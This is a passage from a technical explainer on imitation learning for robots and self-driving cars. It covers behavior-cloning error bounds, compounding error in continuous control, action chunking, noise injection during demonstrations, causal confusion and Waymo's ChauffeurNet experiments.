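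To turn this into a cost, let R be the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the extra cost by a constant times R · log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound shrinks more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

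The number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the horizon T if two further conditions hold. First, the set of candidates must not grow with T, which is reasonable when one network of fixed size chooses the action at every step. Second, R must not grow with T. R stays fixed if a run counts only as a success or failure, but if every step can cost 1, then R = T and the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

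Under the shared assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy, Foster and colleagues found that interactive imitation, in which the expert also labels states the learner reaches, has no general advantage over cloning. Cloning with the logarithmic loss is optimal in the worst case, even compared with interactive methods. Interaction may still save many demonstrations on some easier problems.

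### Why the two results agree

The quadratic bound is derived for a fixed error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations, n. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error rate per step can fall as their length, T, rises.

In the simple case above, suppose the learned rule departs from the expert in a small fraction p of runs, with its slips spread evenly over the steps. Its error rate is then about p/T. Putting that into the quadratic bound gives T² · p/T = Tp, the same as R · p when every step can cost 1. If ε stays at 0.001 while the task grows from 100 to 1,000 steps, the policy slips in 63 percent of runs instead of 9.5 percent. A thousand demonstrations of the longer task would almost certainly have ruled out such a policy.

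If the mistakes are not spread evenly, the quadratic bound may far exceed the actual loss. For example, a policy might match the expert in 99 runs out of 100 and disagree at every step of the other one. Its error rate is 0.01, so with T = 100 the bound on its average loss is 100 steps, the entire run, but its average loss is at most one step.

Spencer and colleagues had already found that plain behavior cloning did very well on the standard simulated benchmarks of the time, where the network could represent the expert. They concluded that these benchmarks were so easy that they did not reproduce the compounding errors seen on real robots.

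### What a table of states can guarantee

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, noticed a gap in the older argument. Ross and Bagnell had constructed a problem in which *some* policy with error rate ε loses about T²ε, but cloning need not produce that policy, and on this problem it copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

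Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for problems that are hard for every algorithm. They studied the *tabular* case, with a finite list of |S| states and no assumption that similar states call for similar actions. With n demonstrations, every algorithm loses at least about |S|T²/n on some problem, even if it can query the expert during n runs of its own. Some states never come up in those runs, so the learner can't query the expert about them. When it later reaches one, it has to guess, and in these problems it can't recover from a wrong guess.

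Cloning achieves this limit, up to a constant, when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. A learner that knows the dynamics, for example from an accurate simulator, can reduce T² to T^1.5.

This result agrees with that of Foster and colleagues. A table that can hold a different action for every state and step allows |A|^(|S|T) policies, where |A| is the number of actions, so log |Π| is proportional to T. Setting R = T then gives |S|T²/n, apart from a factor of log |A|. The quadratic growth in T comes from having to learn each step separately.

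In the tabular analysis, limiting the loss to one step's worth of reward takes about ten million demonstrations, ignoring constants, even with only 1,000 states and 100 steps. A robot with six joints and 100 positions per joint has at least a trillion states. Cloning is practical on robots only because networks generalize from one state to similar ones, which the tabular analysis leaves out by design.

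### When the learner cannot match the expert

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) separates three sources of imitation error: imperfect optimization, too few demonstrations, and *misspecification*, meaning that no policy in the learner's class behaves like the expert. Foster and colleagues showed that a shortage of demonstrations need not become more harmful as the horizon grows. That result does not extend to misspecification, which is common in robotics. One example is the planner in the previous section that had information about which drawer held the screwdriver.

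Rohatgi and colleagues proved that the horizon then matters again. In some problems, the best available policy is within a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 of the expert, but minimizing the logarithmic loss selects a policy whose distance is roughly T times as large, up to a fixed ceiling. In the worst case, this factor of T affects any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, even if it uses the same losses as interactive methods. Another estimator avoids the growth in principle, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

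Interaction may still help with misspecification in another way. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that a learner that can query the expert needs to represent only the expert's Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward after each action. The Q-function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for instance when the expert chooses arbitrarily among many equally good actions. Without interaction, being able to represent the Q-function is not enough. In simulated control tasks, their method had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

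Sriraman and colleagues considered an expert who occasionally makes mistakes. At each step, the demonstrator's action comes from some other source with probability η, and the learner should do as well as the demonstrator would without those mistakes. If one wrong action leads off the path for good, only a flawless demonstration shows the end of the path, and the chance of a flawless run shrinks exponentially with its length. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed for a task of T steps grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2). With mistakes in 5 percent of steps, this is a factor of about 190 for 100 steps and 10²² for 1,000. If the learner can interact with the expert, the number grows only as a polynomial in T, because the learner can return to the right states and query the expert again. Human operators also make mistakes, but the experiments used arithmetic and language models, so the effect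 is untested on robots.

### Matching a motor command exactly

All these guarantees for cloning count an action as either right or wrong, or use a distance that is equivalent when the expert is deterministic. That works for button presses, where a well-trained policy can match the expert exactly almost every time. But motor commands are real numbers, so if the expert commands 0.3127 radians per second and the policy commands 0.3128, the policy's action counts as wrong.

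*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how badly the assumption can fail, using a smooth expert whose command depends on one number between 0 and 1. A learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n from n noiseless examples, but in the worst case its expected rate of exact matches is zero, however large n is. The error rate ε is then 1, so the quadratic bound allows a loss of T² steps in a run of only T steps. The Hellinger distance fails in the same way, because two deterministic policies that issue slightly different commands have no overlap.

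Rounding the commands to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors still affect the robot's motion and in some systems can grow exponentially with T.

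## Why errors can grow exponentially in continuous motion, and what prevents it

Since continuous motor commands are almost never exactly right, what matters is how large the error becomes. A simple model follows the distance e between the robot and the path the expert would have taken:

e(t+1) = λ · e(t) + δ.

At every step, the policy adds a new error δ, and the motion multiplies the existing error by λ. If the error starts at zero, after t steps it is δ(λ^t − 1)/(λ − 1), or tδ if λ = 1. The table uses δ = 1 mm. For the arm on the workbench, 50 steps take one second.

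| λ | Error after 50 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1.0 | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.1 | 1.16 m | 138 m |

With λ = 0.9, old errors fade and the total levels off at δ/(1 − λ), however long the run. With λ = 1.1, the error grows exponentially until the arm hits something. A policy ten times as accurate would reduce the error from 1.16 m to about 12 cm, but after 24 more steps it would be back to about 1.16 m.

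### Stability with and without feedback

The value of λ depends on both the machine and the policy. Suppose an error x becomes a·x + u at the next step, where u = k·x is the policy's response, proportional to the error. Then λ = a + k. A machine with a = 1.1 is unstable by itself, but a policy with k = −0.2 lowers λ to 0.9 and stabilizes it. A policy can also destabilize a machine that would settle by itself, as when a = 0.9 and k = 0.2, which gives λ = 1.1.

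A system is *open-loop stable* if errors fade while the robot plays back a fixed list of commands. An arm whose commands are target positions usually has this property, because its motor controllers pull it toward each target from wherever it is. A walking robot usually lacks it and falls over. A system is *closed-loop stable* if errors fade while a policy chooses each command based on the current state.

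Control theorists make this precise with *incremental input-to-state stability*. In the exponential version, there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two runs, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′, satisfy

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. In words, the effect of a different starting point dies away exponentially, and so does the effect of every difference in the commands. If the commands never differ by more than δ, they add at most Cδ/(1 − ρ) to the gap between the runs. For closed-loop stability, u and u′ stand for disturbances added to the policy's own commands.

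Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation can be unsafe even when the machine is open-loop stable and the expert keeps it closed-loop stable.

### Two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

Their proof rests on a pair of small systems. Each has a state with two numbers, x and y, and takes two commands, u and v. With one choice of their parameter, the next state is:

- system 1: x becomes 1.2x + 0.3y + u, and y becomes −0.3x + 0.6y + v
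- system 2: x becomes −0.95x + 0.3y + u, and y becomes 0.6y + v

Both systems settle to zero if the commands are zero, and each also stays stable under its own expert. In the demonstrations, x is always zero. When x is zero, both experts command u = −0.3y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks by 40 percent per step. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical.

The experts differ only when x is not zero, when the first adds −1.2x to u and the second adds +0.95x. These reactions push in opposite directions, and neither appears in any demonstration.

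A smooth policy, whose commands change gradually with the state, is almost linear near zero. If it has copied the demonstrations well, its command there is close to u = a·x − 0.3y for some number a that the data do not determine. Each step multiplies the error x by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if a is below −0.2, and in system 2 only if a is above −0.05, so no value of a shrinks it in both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the error grows by 7.5 percent per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

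System 1 would have been stable with no commands, so imitating the expert causes the errors to grow. An error in x changes y, and y then pushes x back. The copied command −0.3y cancels that push. The expert replaced it with another reaction, which the learner hasn't learned.

A learner could copy these linear experts perfectly and never leave the line x = 0, so the full proof adds a first step in which the expert's command is a complicated function of the starting state. The learner can only approximate this function from n demonstrations, which leaves a small error in x that later steps magnify.

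The resulting theorem applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory, and are either deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. Let ε be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states. For any learning algorithm that produces such a policy, there is a system in the family where the expected extra cost is at least a constant times 1.05^T · ε, up to a fixed ceiling. When T is 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

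This result also applies to offline reinforcement learning. The cost function is the same for every system in the family, so knowing it does not reveal which system produced the data. The theorem places conditions only on the form of the final policy, not on how an algorithm learned it. Knowing the dynamics would help, because the learner could then reject any policy that makes the real system unstable.

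The result is stronger if the machine may be open-loop unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed systems that their experts stabilize perfectly, but where every learner's performance gap to the expert grows at least as fast as 2^T · ε until it reaches a ceiling. Giving the learner memory, randomness or abrupt reactions doesn't prevent this growth, so avoiding it requires different data or interaction. The construction needs a state with at least 43 dimensions for a run of 100 steps, which is not many for a legged robot, whose state includes all its joint angles and speeds.

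These are worst-case results about systems built to be difficult, so they don't predict how quickly errors grow on a particular robot. They do rule out a general guarantee based only on a stable machine, a stable expert and low imitation error.

### What escapes the lower bound

For open-loop stable systems, the theorem does not apply to policies that are not smooth, have memory, or vary their randomness with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which an error x becomes either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ is greater than 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between u = ρx and u = −ρx removes the error within two steps, because one of the two cancels it. Choosing between them at random also usually works, but a series of wrong choices makes the error very large. These policies work for this example but are not general solutions.

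Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a simulated version of their hard system. With more training, ordinary behavior cloning fitted held-out demonstrations better but performed worse when run on the system. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions over several steps, performed better, and executing four or eight actions at a time helped further. Random commands still performed better than all the learned policies over a full run because they did not disrupt the system's natural stability.

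Better data can also prevent exponential error growth. If the demonstrated states are spread smoothly in every direction around the expert's path, and the expert keeps the system stable, the performance gap between plain behavior cloning and the expert grows only in proportion to T once the imitation error is small enough. This holds even for open-loop unstable machines. But human demonstrations tend to stay close to a few paths, so someone has to add the spread deliberately.

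In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for each of these possibilities, one for machines that are open-loop stable and one for machines that may not be.

### Action chunking on a stable machine

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once, and the robot executes some of them before observing its state again. The policy can't respond to the robot's latest errors during a chunk, so it can't amplify them. If the robot is open-loop stable, the errors fade during the chunk.

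The stability formula shows how long a chunk has to be. Suppose two runs are a distance e apart when a chunk of ℓ actions begins. The policy plans the chunk as if it were simulating its own behavior in an internal model, and suppose that this simulated behavior is stable with the same C and ρ as the real machine. If a change in state changes a command by at most L times as much, the planned commands differ by at most L·C·ρ^(k−1)·e at step k. Putting this into the formula gives a distance at the end of the chunk of at most

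(C·ρ^ℓ + ℓ·L·C²·ρ^(ℓ−1)) · e.

If the chunk is long enough, the bracket is below 1 and the runs move closer together with every chunk. With C = L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the chunk needs 13 actions. The necessary length grows only logarithmically with C and L, and Zhang and colleagues expect little benefit from making chunks much longer than that.

The theorem states that, with sufficiently long action chunks, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on the run's length T. The policy must behave stably in some internal model, which need not match the real machine, but ordinary training does not enforce this stability. The robot must also execute the chunk, because the exponential lower bound still applies if it predicts many actions and uses only the first.

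Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a precise robomimic assembly task, with 100 demonstrations from a memoryless expert and a policy that saw the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the policy had learned to predict made much less difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is not open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance. This contrast is good evidence that stability matters, and a reason to check a method that works on a workbench arm before using it on a legged robot or a drone.

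### Noise while the expert acts

For machines that may be open-loop unstable, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected. While the expert controls the machine, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before it reaches the motors, but the dataset records the command the expert intended. If the expert's rule is π*, then in state x the machine receives π*(x) + σz, where z is random noise of size at most 1, and the dataset stores x with π*(x).

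In the two systems above, one such disturbance would reveal the difference, because it would move x away from zero and the expert would respond with either −1.2x or +0.95x.

The noise does not have to cover every possible state, because it enters the system through the motor commands, as a policy's mistakes do. To a first approximation, the system amplifies both in the same directions, so the data contain the most information about the directions in which errors grow fastest.

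The dataset must contain the intended commands rather than the disturbed ones. On HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed commands was catastrophic at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved the policy. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise. In a nonlinear system, random disturbances do not average out, so noisy runs drift away from the path the expert would normally follow. Zhang and colleagues proved that learning only from noisy runs can leave an error that more data will not remove.

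When half the demonstration runs are noisy, their theorem bounds the squared error over a whole run by a constant times T/σ² times the squared error on the demonstrations, so the bound grows linearly in T instead of exponentially. The theorem requires a deterministic, memoryless expert that stabilizes the system. The dynamics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth, and a hard contact, such as a foot striking the floor, breaks this assumption. The noise level σ must also stay below a limit set by how sharply the system and the policies curve.

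Noise helped on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, even though both involve such contacts. On HalfCheetah, sufficiently large noise did about as well as methods that consult the expert again after each round of training. On Humanoid, it was more reliable than those methods. Once the dataset had enough noisy runs, their exact proportion made little difference.

### DART and the cost of noise on a real machine

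The idea is older than this theory. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, injected noise into demonstrations and matched it to the mistakes they expected the learned policy to make. Their method repeats four steps:

1. An expert demonstrates the task while the computer disturbs the commands.
2. The algorithm trains a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. It compares the policy's commands with the expert's, and computes the covariance matrix of the differences, which describes how large the errors are and in which directions they point.
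4. It scales this matrix to the total error expected of the final policy, and uses Gaussian noise with that covariance in the next round.

The expert therefore practices recovering from roughly the errors the robot will make. Laskey and colleagues proved that the total loss on the noisy demonstrations differs from the total loss in the robot's own runs by at most T·√(D/2), where T is the number of steps in a run and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two sets of runs are distributed. With a deterministic expert and no noise, D is infinite as soon as the policy makes any error. Noise makes D finite, but each step's loss is at most 1, so the totals can never differ by more than T, and the bound is informative only when D is below 2.

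In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger, a method in which the learned policy acts and the expert labels the states it reaches, but DART was much less risky during training. On Humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran scored 80 percent below the expert. When four people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, the robot performed 62 percent better on average with DART than with ordinary behavior cloning.

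But a 5 percent loss of reward is an average, so it is a poor guide to the worst disturbance. Noise injection is a form of exploration even though an expert is in control, and on a dangerous machine it can push a blade toward a hand or a drone toward a wall. Jerky commands also wear out gears. The noise in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is bounded, unlike DART's Gaussian noise, so an engineer can at least work out in advance the largest disturbance and whether the expert has room to correct it.

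Reducing the noise is safer but weakens the guarantee, because the bound contains the factor 1/σ² and halving σ quadruples it. Both analyses also assume that the noise doesn't change the expert's behavior, but people may tense up or slow down when disturbed. This method is safest in a simulator with a scripted expert, as long as the simulator reproduces how the real machine responds to being pushed.

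In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) alter the recorded joint angles and gripper position in existing demonstrations instead of disturbing the robot. Their method, PARS, trains the policy to rejoin the original path by the later part of its predicted sequence, leaving the first part free for a correction. This raised average success across 51 simulated manipulation tasks. PARS changes only the robot's own recorded position, so it can't show how a cup tips when the arm nudges it. Park and Lee also derive conditions that keep the free part of the motion within speed and acceleration limits, but these do not rule out a collision.

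### The dispute over why chunking works

Zhang and colleagues showed that chunking can stop errors from compounding even when the expert has no memory. With human demonstrations, though, chunking may work mainly for another reason. People pause, follow plans and count repetitions, which takes memory, but most robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this mismatch matters more. They trained diffusion policies that took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many actions the robot executed before taking a new observation. The four simulated tasks were attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and working in a kitchen. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often at an intermediate number of actions on every task, whereas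 policies trained on demonstrations from experts without memory succeeded most often when the robot took a new observation after every action.

For the table-leg task, the team then added humanlike habits to the memoryless script: hidden plans, pauses of up to 16 steps, and a hidden number of repeated alignment movements. With these habits, executing several actions at a time worked best again, and the failures suggest why. If an expert waits ten steps before grasping, the frames during the wait all look alike. A policy that receives only two of them can't distinguish the start of the wait from its end, so the robot may hover over the table leg until time runs out. A chunk of actions that begins before the pause can carry the robot through it.

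Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding error on the table-leg task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, which supports Zhang and colleagues. From 200 demonstrations upward, adding data only slightly affected the best number of actions to execute at a time. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, in which an expert takes over when the policy fails, shifted that number down slightly with the memoryless expert and not at all with the other expert. Noise injection raised success at some settings but did not clearly favor shorter execution. The evidence is careful, but the comparison with compounding error covers only one task.

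In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations differently, by testing *delayed* policies. These choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They make as many decisions as ordinary policies, so any benefit can't come from making fewer. The team also tried picking the delay at random at each step. The table gives the percentage success rates in simulation with the best chunk length or delay.

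| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Two-arm transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A delay helps partly because human demonstrators act on what they saw a moment ago. On Libero-90, an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the demonstrator's action better than the current one did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped on several tasks where the current observation predicted the action as well as an earlier one.

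Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the remainder to compounding error. An older observation was made when the robot had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. In their worst-case analysis, error can grow as 2^T for an ordinary policy, but at most as (k+1)^(T/k) for one that uses chunks or delays of k steps. With T = 100 and k = 10, this lowers the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰, still far too large for a useful guarantee. For an arm that follows absolute position commands closely, their analysis gives much slower growth, about T² without chunks and T²/k with them.

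One proposed explanation for the advantage of random over fixed delays is an ensemble effect, since a chunked policy has in effect learned many predictors, one for each delay. This explanation is less convincing because ensembles usually help by averaging out individual errors, but averaging these predictions gave only 42.2 percent on Tool Hang. Training several separate networks did raise two-arm transport from 12.6 to 41.5 percent. On a real arm, random delays matched or beat chunking across three tasks, with 50 trials per method on each.

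Park and Levine used OCBench, their simulated benchmark with humanlike scripts, to test whether enough data would eliminate the problem. They trained on a continuous stream of new demonstrations, so the policies never ran out of data. Policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that chose chunks of 25 actions worked. Random delays worked well, but not as well as chunking. When the script replanned at every step, which removed its memory, the gap narrowed but did not close.

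The four studies agree that chunking helps a policy with little memory imitate an expert who has more. They disagree about how much it helps when the expert has no memory. Zeng and colleagues found no benefit with 200 or more demonstrations, whereas Park and Levine still found one, as did Zhang and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Tool Hang result reflects the small dataset, or an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, since keeping only its successes could make the remaining demonstrations depend on the past. That may explain the Tool Hang result, but it doesn't explain the result on OCBench.

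Control rate may account for part of the difference. OCBench runs at 50 commands a second, while Zeng and colleagues' tasks run at 10 to 30. Lazzati and colleagues found that delays could replace chunks at 15 to 20 commands a second but not at 50 to 60. This may be because people adjust their movements only a few times a second, and the commands between adjustments belong together.

### What chunking costs in reaction time

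A robot executing a chunk of actions does not respond to what happens in the meantime. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, long chunks led the robot to miss sockets and to keep screwing while a table top slid away, although nothing in these scenes moved by itself. Delays cause a similar problem, because a policy acting on an old observation also responds to changes late.

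Giving the policy more memory could make long chunks unnecessary. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, Zeng and colleagues found that policies that remembered two frames did best when executing six actions at a time, while those that remembered 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2 percent of the time and the best short-memory policy 90.6 percent, but with 500 test runs each, the difference could be chance. On a real two-armed robot, policies with eight frames and chunks of two actions were compared with the best two-frame policies, which used chunks of eight. The eight-frame policies succeeded 90 percent of the time at shaking a single pill out of a bottle, against 75 percent, and 85 percent of the time at sliding paper into a small bag, against 80 percent. These differences are also uncertain,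 with only 20 trials per setting, but the long-memory policies reacted four times as often with no apparent loss of success.

More memory does not reliably help, though. In OCBench, policies that saw the previous 24 states as well as the current one fitted the demonstrations better but performed worse, even with unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues used special network designs for several tasks, and success on the real robot fell again at 12 frames.

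The reaction time of the arm on the workbench affects safety as well as performance. If the arm moves at half a meter per second and a hand appears just after a 25-action chunk begins, the arm travels 25 cm before the policy gets a new observation. A rule that stops the arm within 30 cm of a hand must therefore check the sensor at every step and be able to interrupt the chunk.

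## Misleading cues and changed conditions

A policy can match its demonstrations almost perfectly and still fail because it responds to the wrong cue. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second. The driver brakes in the first 299 frames and releases the brake in the last. The rule "if the car is standing still, stay still" matches the driver in 99.7 percent of the frames, but a car that follows it never drives off.

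What researchers call *causal confusion* occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. For example, a driver waits because the light is red, but the car's own speed predicts the next action almost as well, so the policy may rely on speed instead.

### When more information makes a policy worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. That works on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A policy that sees only the windshield has to learn from the pedestrian.

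"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the effect of adding the previous action to a policy's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a digit on the screen. With the network and demonstrations otherwise unchanged, policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the digit was better at predicting the actions in held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

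The same thing happened in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, though the counts varied widely. Past positions reveal past actions, and because people drive smoothly, the last action usually predicts the next one well. When the policy is driving, the last action is its own, so it continues its own mistakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*.

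To avoid misleading cues, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random parts of the input hidden, so that it could act on any subset of the inputs. They then ran it with different subsets and kept the inputs that led to high rewards. Tens of runs were enough on the two control tasks. Hiding inputs at random without this selection helped less, and improved results on only one of the three Atari games. But selecting inputs this way requires running policies that respond to the wrong cues, which is unacceptable for a car in traffic.

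### The car that stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the stopped-car problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their policy received a camera image, a route instruction and the car's speed. It needed the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, but it also learned from it that a stopped car stays stopped. The team called this the *inertia problem*, and counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without trying to accelerate for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

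The share of inertia failures rose as the training data increased from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours performed best, because the longer recordings mostly added more of the same ordinary driving.

This is consistent with the result by Foster and colleagues that enough demonstrations rule out bad policies. A policy that never drives off after stopping differs from the expert in every run that contains a red light. But their result assumes the logarithmic loss and a learner that can represent the expert. Codevilla and colleagues minimized the average absolute error, which one frame out of 300 barely affects, and their scripted expert had access to the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians.

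A partial remedy was to make the network also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it had to learn visual signs of speed such as a clear road or a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic, and some cars still stayed stopped.

### Memory in recent policies

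The section on continuous motion described how a lack of memory hurts policies that imitate people. Adding memory has often failed to help, partly because of the copycat problem.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well each action could be predicted from the one before it. The link between consecutive actions was stronger in older policies that output a single best guess than in the demonstrations, as the copycat problem would suggest. It was far weaker in diffusion policies, so these policies relied too little on their past. Training them to output past actions along with future ones tripled the average success rate of long-memory policies.

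This helped less consistently on harder tasks. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of input or training on a real two-armed robot, using tasks that cannot be done reliably without memory. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | History, also predicting past actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks, on average | 14 | 13 | 32 | 54 |
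| Search drawers for a key | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Swap a mug | 0 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Sort and rebuild a stack | 7 | 21 | 52 | 56 |

With plain history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Mark and colleagues attribute this to missing coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations contain few of them. They tested this explanation in a simulated password-entry task by also training the network to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. The predictions became more accurate on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and task success fell from 56 to 19 percent. The better training signal therefore did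 not make up for the missing histories.

Their method keeps only key frames, in which a pretrained vision-language model detects an event such as an opened drawer. The history therefore omits missed grasps, so the robot's runs look more like the demonstrations. Each query to the model takes three to five seconds, which is too slow for some decisions. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by using such a model only during training, to teach a small network what to remember. In the paper's tests, policies that received every past frame never succeeded.

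More varied data may also solve the problem. On the mug task, additional demonstrations at first hurt the policy with plain history, but with enough of them it caught up with the key-frame method. Large pretrained policies seem to benefit too. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *ContextVLA* (Jang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that using eight frames instead of one hurt a diffusion policy on robomimic's nut task but not two VLAs, and traced the difference to pretraining on images and text. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA up to 54 seconds of images plus a written summary of earlier events. It performed well without special measures against copying, and they suggest that their large, diverse dataset may be the reason.

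### ChauffeurNet: why 30 million examples were not enough

In 2018, the self-driving car company Waymo had far more driving data than most laboratories. Its paper *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days of human driving, given as 30 million examples in one passage and 26 million in another. The network's input was a map-like view from above, showing the road, traffic lights, other vehicles, the planned route and the car's own positions over the past eight seconds. It predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, and a conventional controller steered the car along them.

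Plain imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane following, but it could get stuck or collide in a narrow street with a parked car. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane and almost never hit anything, so even 60 days of their driving contained no examples of what to do just before a collision. The team made three main changes.

A network given the car's past positions can predict a stop from the fact that the car is already slowing down, without using the stop sign. When the network itself drives, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. The team therefore removed the past positions from half the training examples, so that the network had to predict the stop from the rest of the scene.

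*Off-course examples.* The team took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new point and back to the original route. This was easy because the input was a drawing, but altering camera images to match would have been hard. Like DART, these examples show the learner how to recover, but they don't require pushing a real car off course. The team deliberately let some of the new paths hit other vehicles or leave the road.

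*Added losses.* The collision loss is

(1/WH) · Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y),

where W and H are the image's width and height, B is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and O is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. Similar losses penalized leaving the road or the intended path. The recorded driving contains no collisions, so the collision loss has little effect once the network imitates well. The off-course examples keep it active. To stop the network from also copying the bad paths, the team either halved the weight of the imitation loss or switched it off in a random half of the examples.

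The table shows how often each version did the right thing in 20 simulated runs per situation, in percent.

| Training | Passes a parked car | Returns to its lane | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with past motion hidden | 20 | 0 | 75 |
| Off-course examples added | 55 | 50 | 95 |
| Losses added as well | 40 | 50 | 95 |
| Same, imitation loss at half weight | 55 | 100 | 100 |
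| Same, imitation loss off in half the examples | 90 | 100 | 85 |

The evidence is clearest for the off-course examples, which improved all three results. The added losses brought no improvement until the team also weakened the imitation loss, and the best way to weaken it depended on the situation. Differences of one or two runs mean little. The experiment doesn't measure how much hiding past motion helped, because every version hid it. The final network responded correctly when the team added or removed stop signs in 20 scenes, so it was using the signs, but any of these techniques could have been responsible.

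The plain version also predicted recorded human driving more accurately than the final version, although it drove much worse. The final version handled turns and stop signs in a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected rare and highly interactive situations to need exploration in simulation, possibly with reinforcement learning, which the section on the robot's own experience covers.

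### When the world changes

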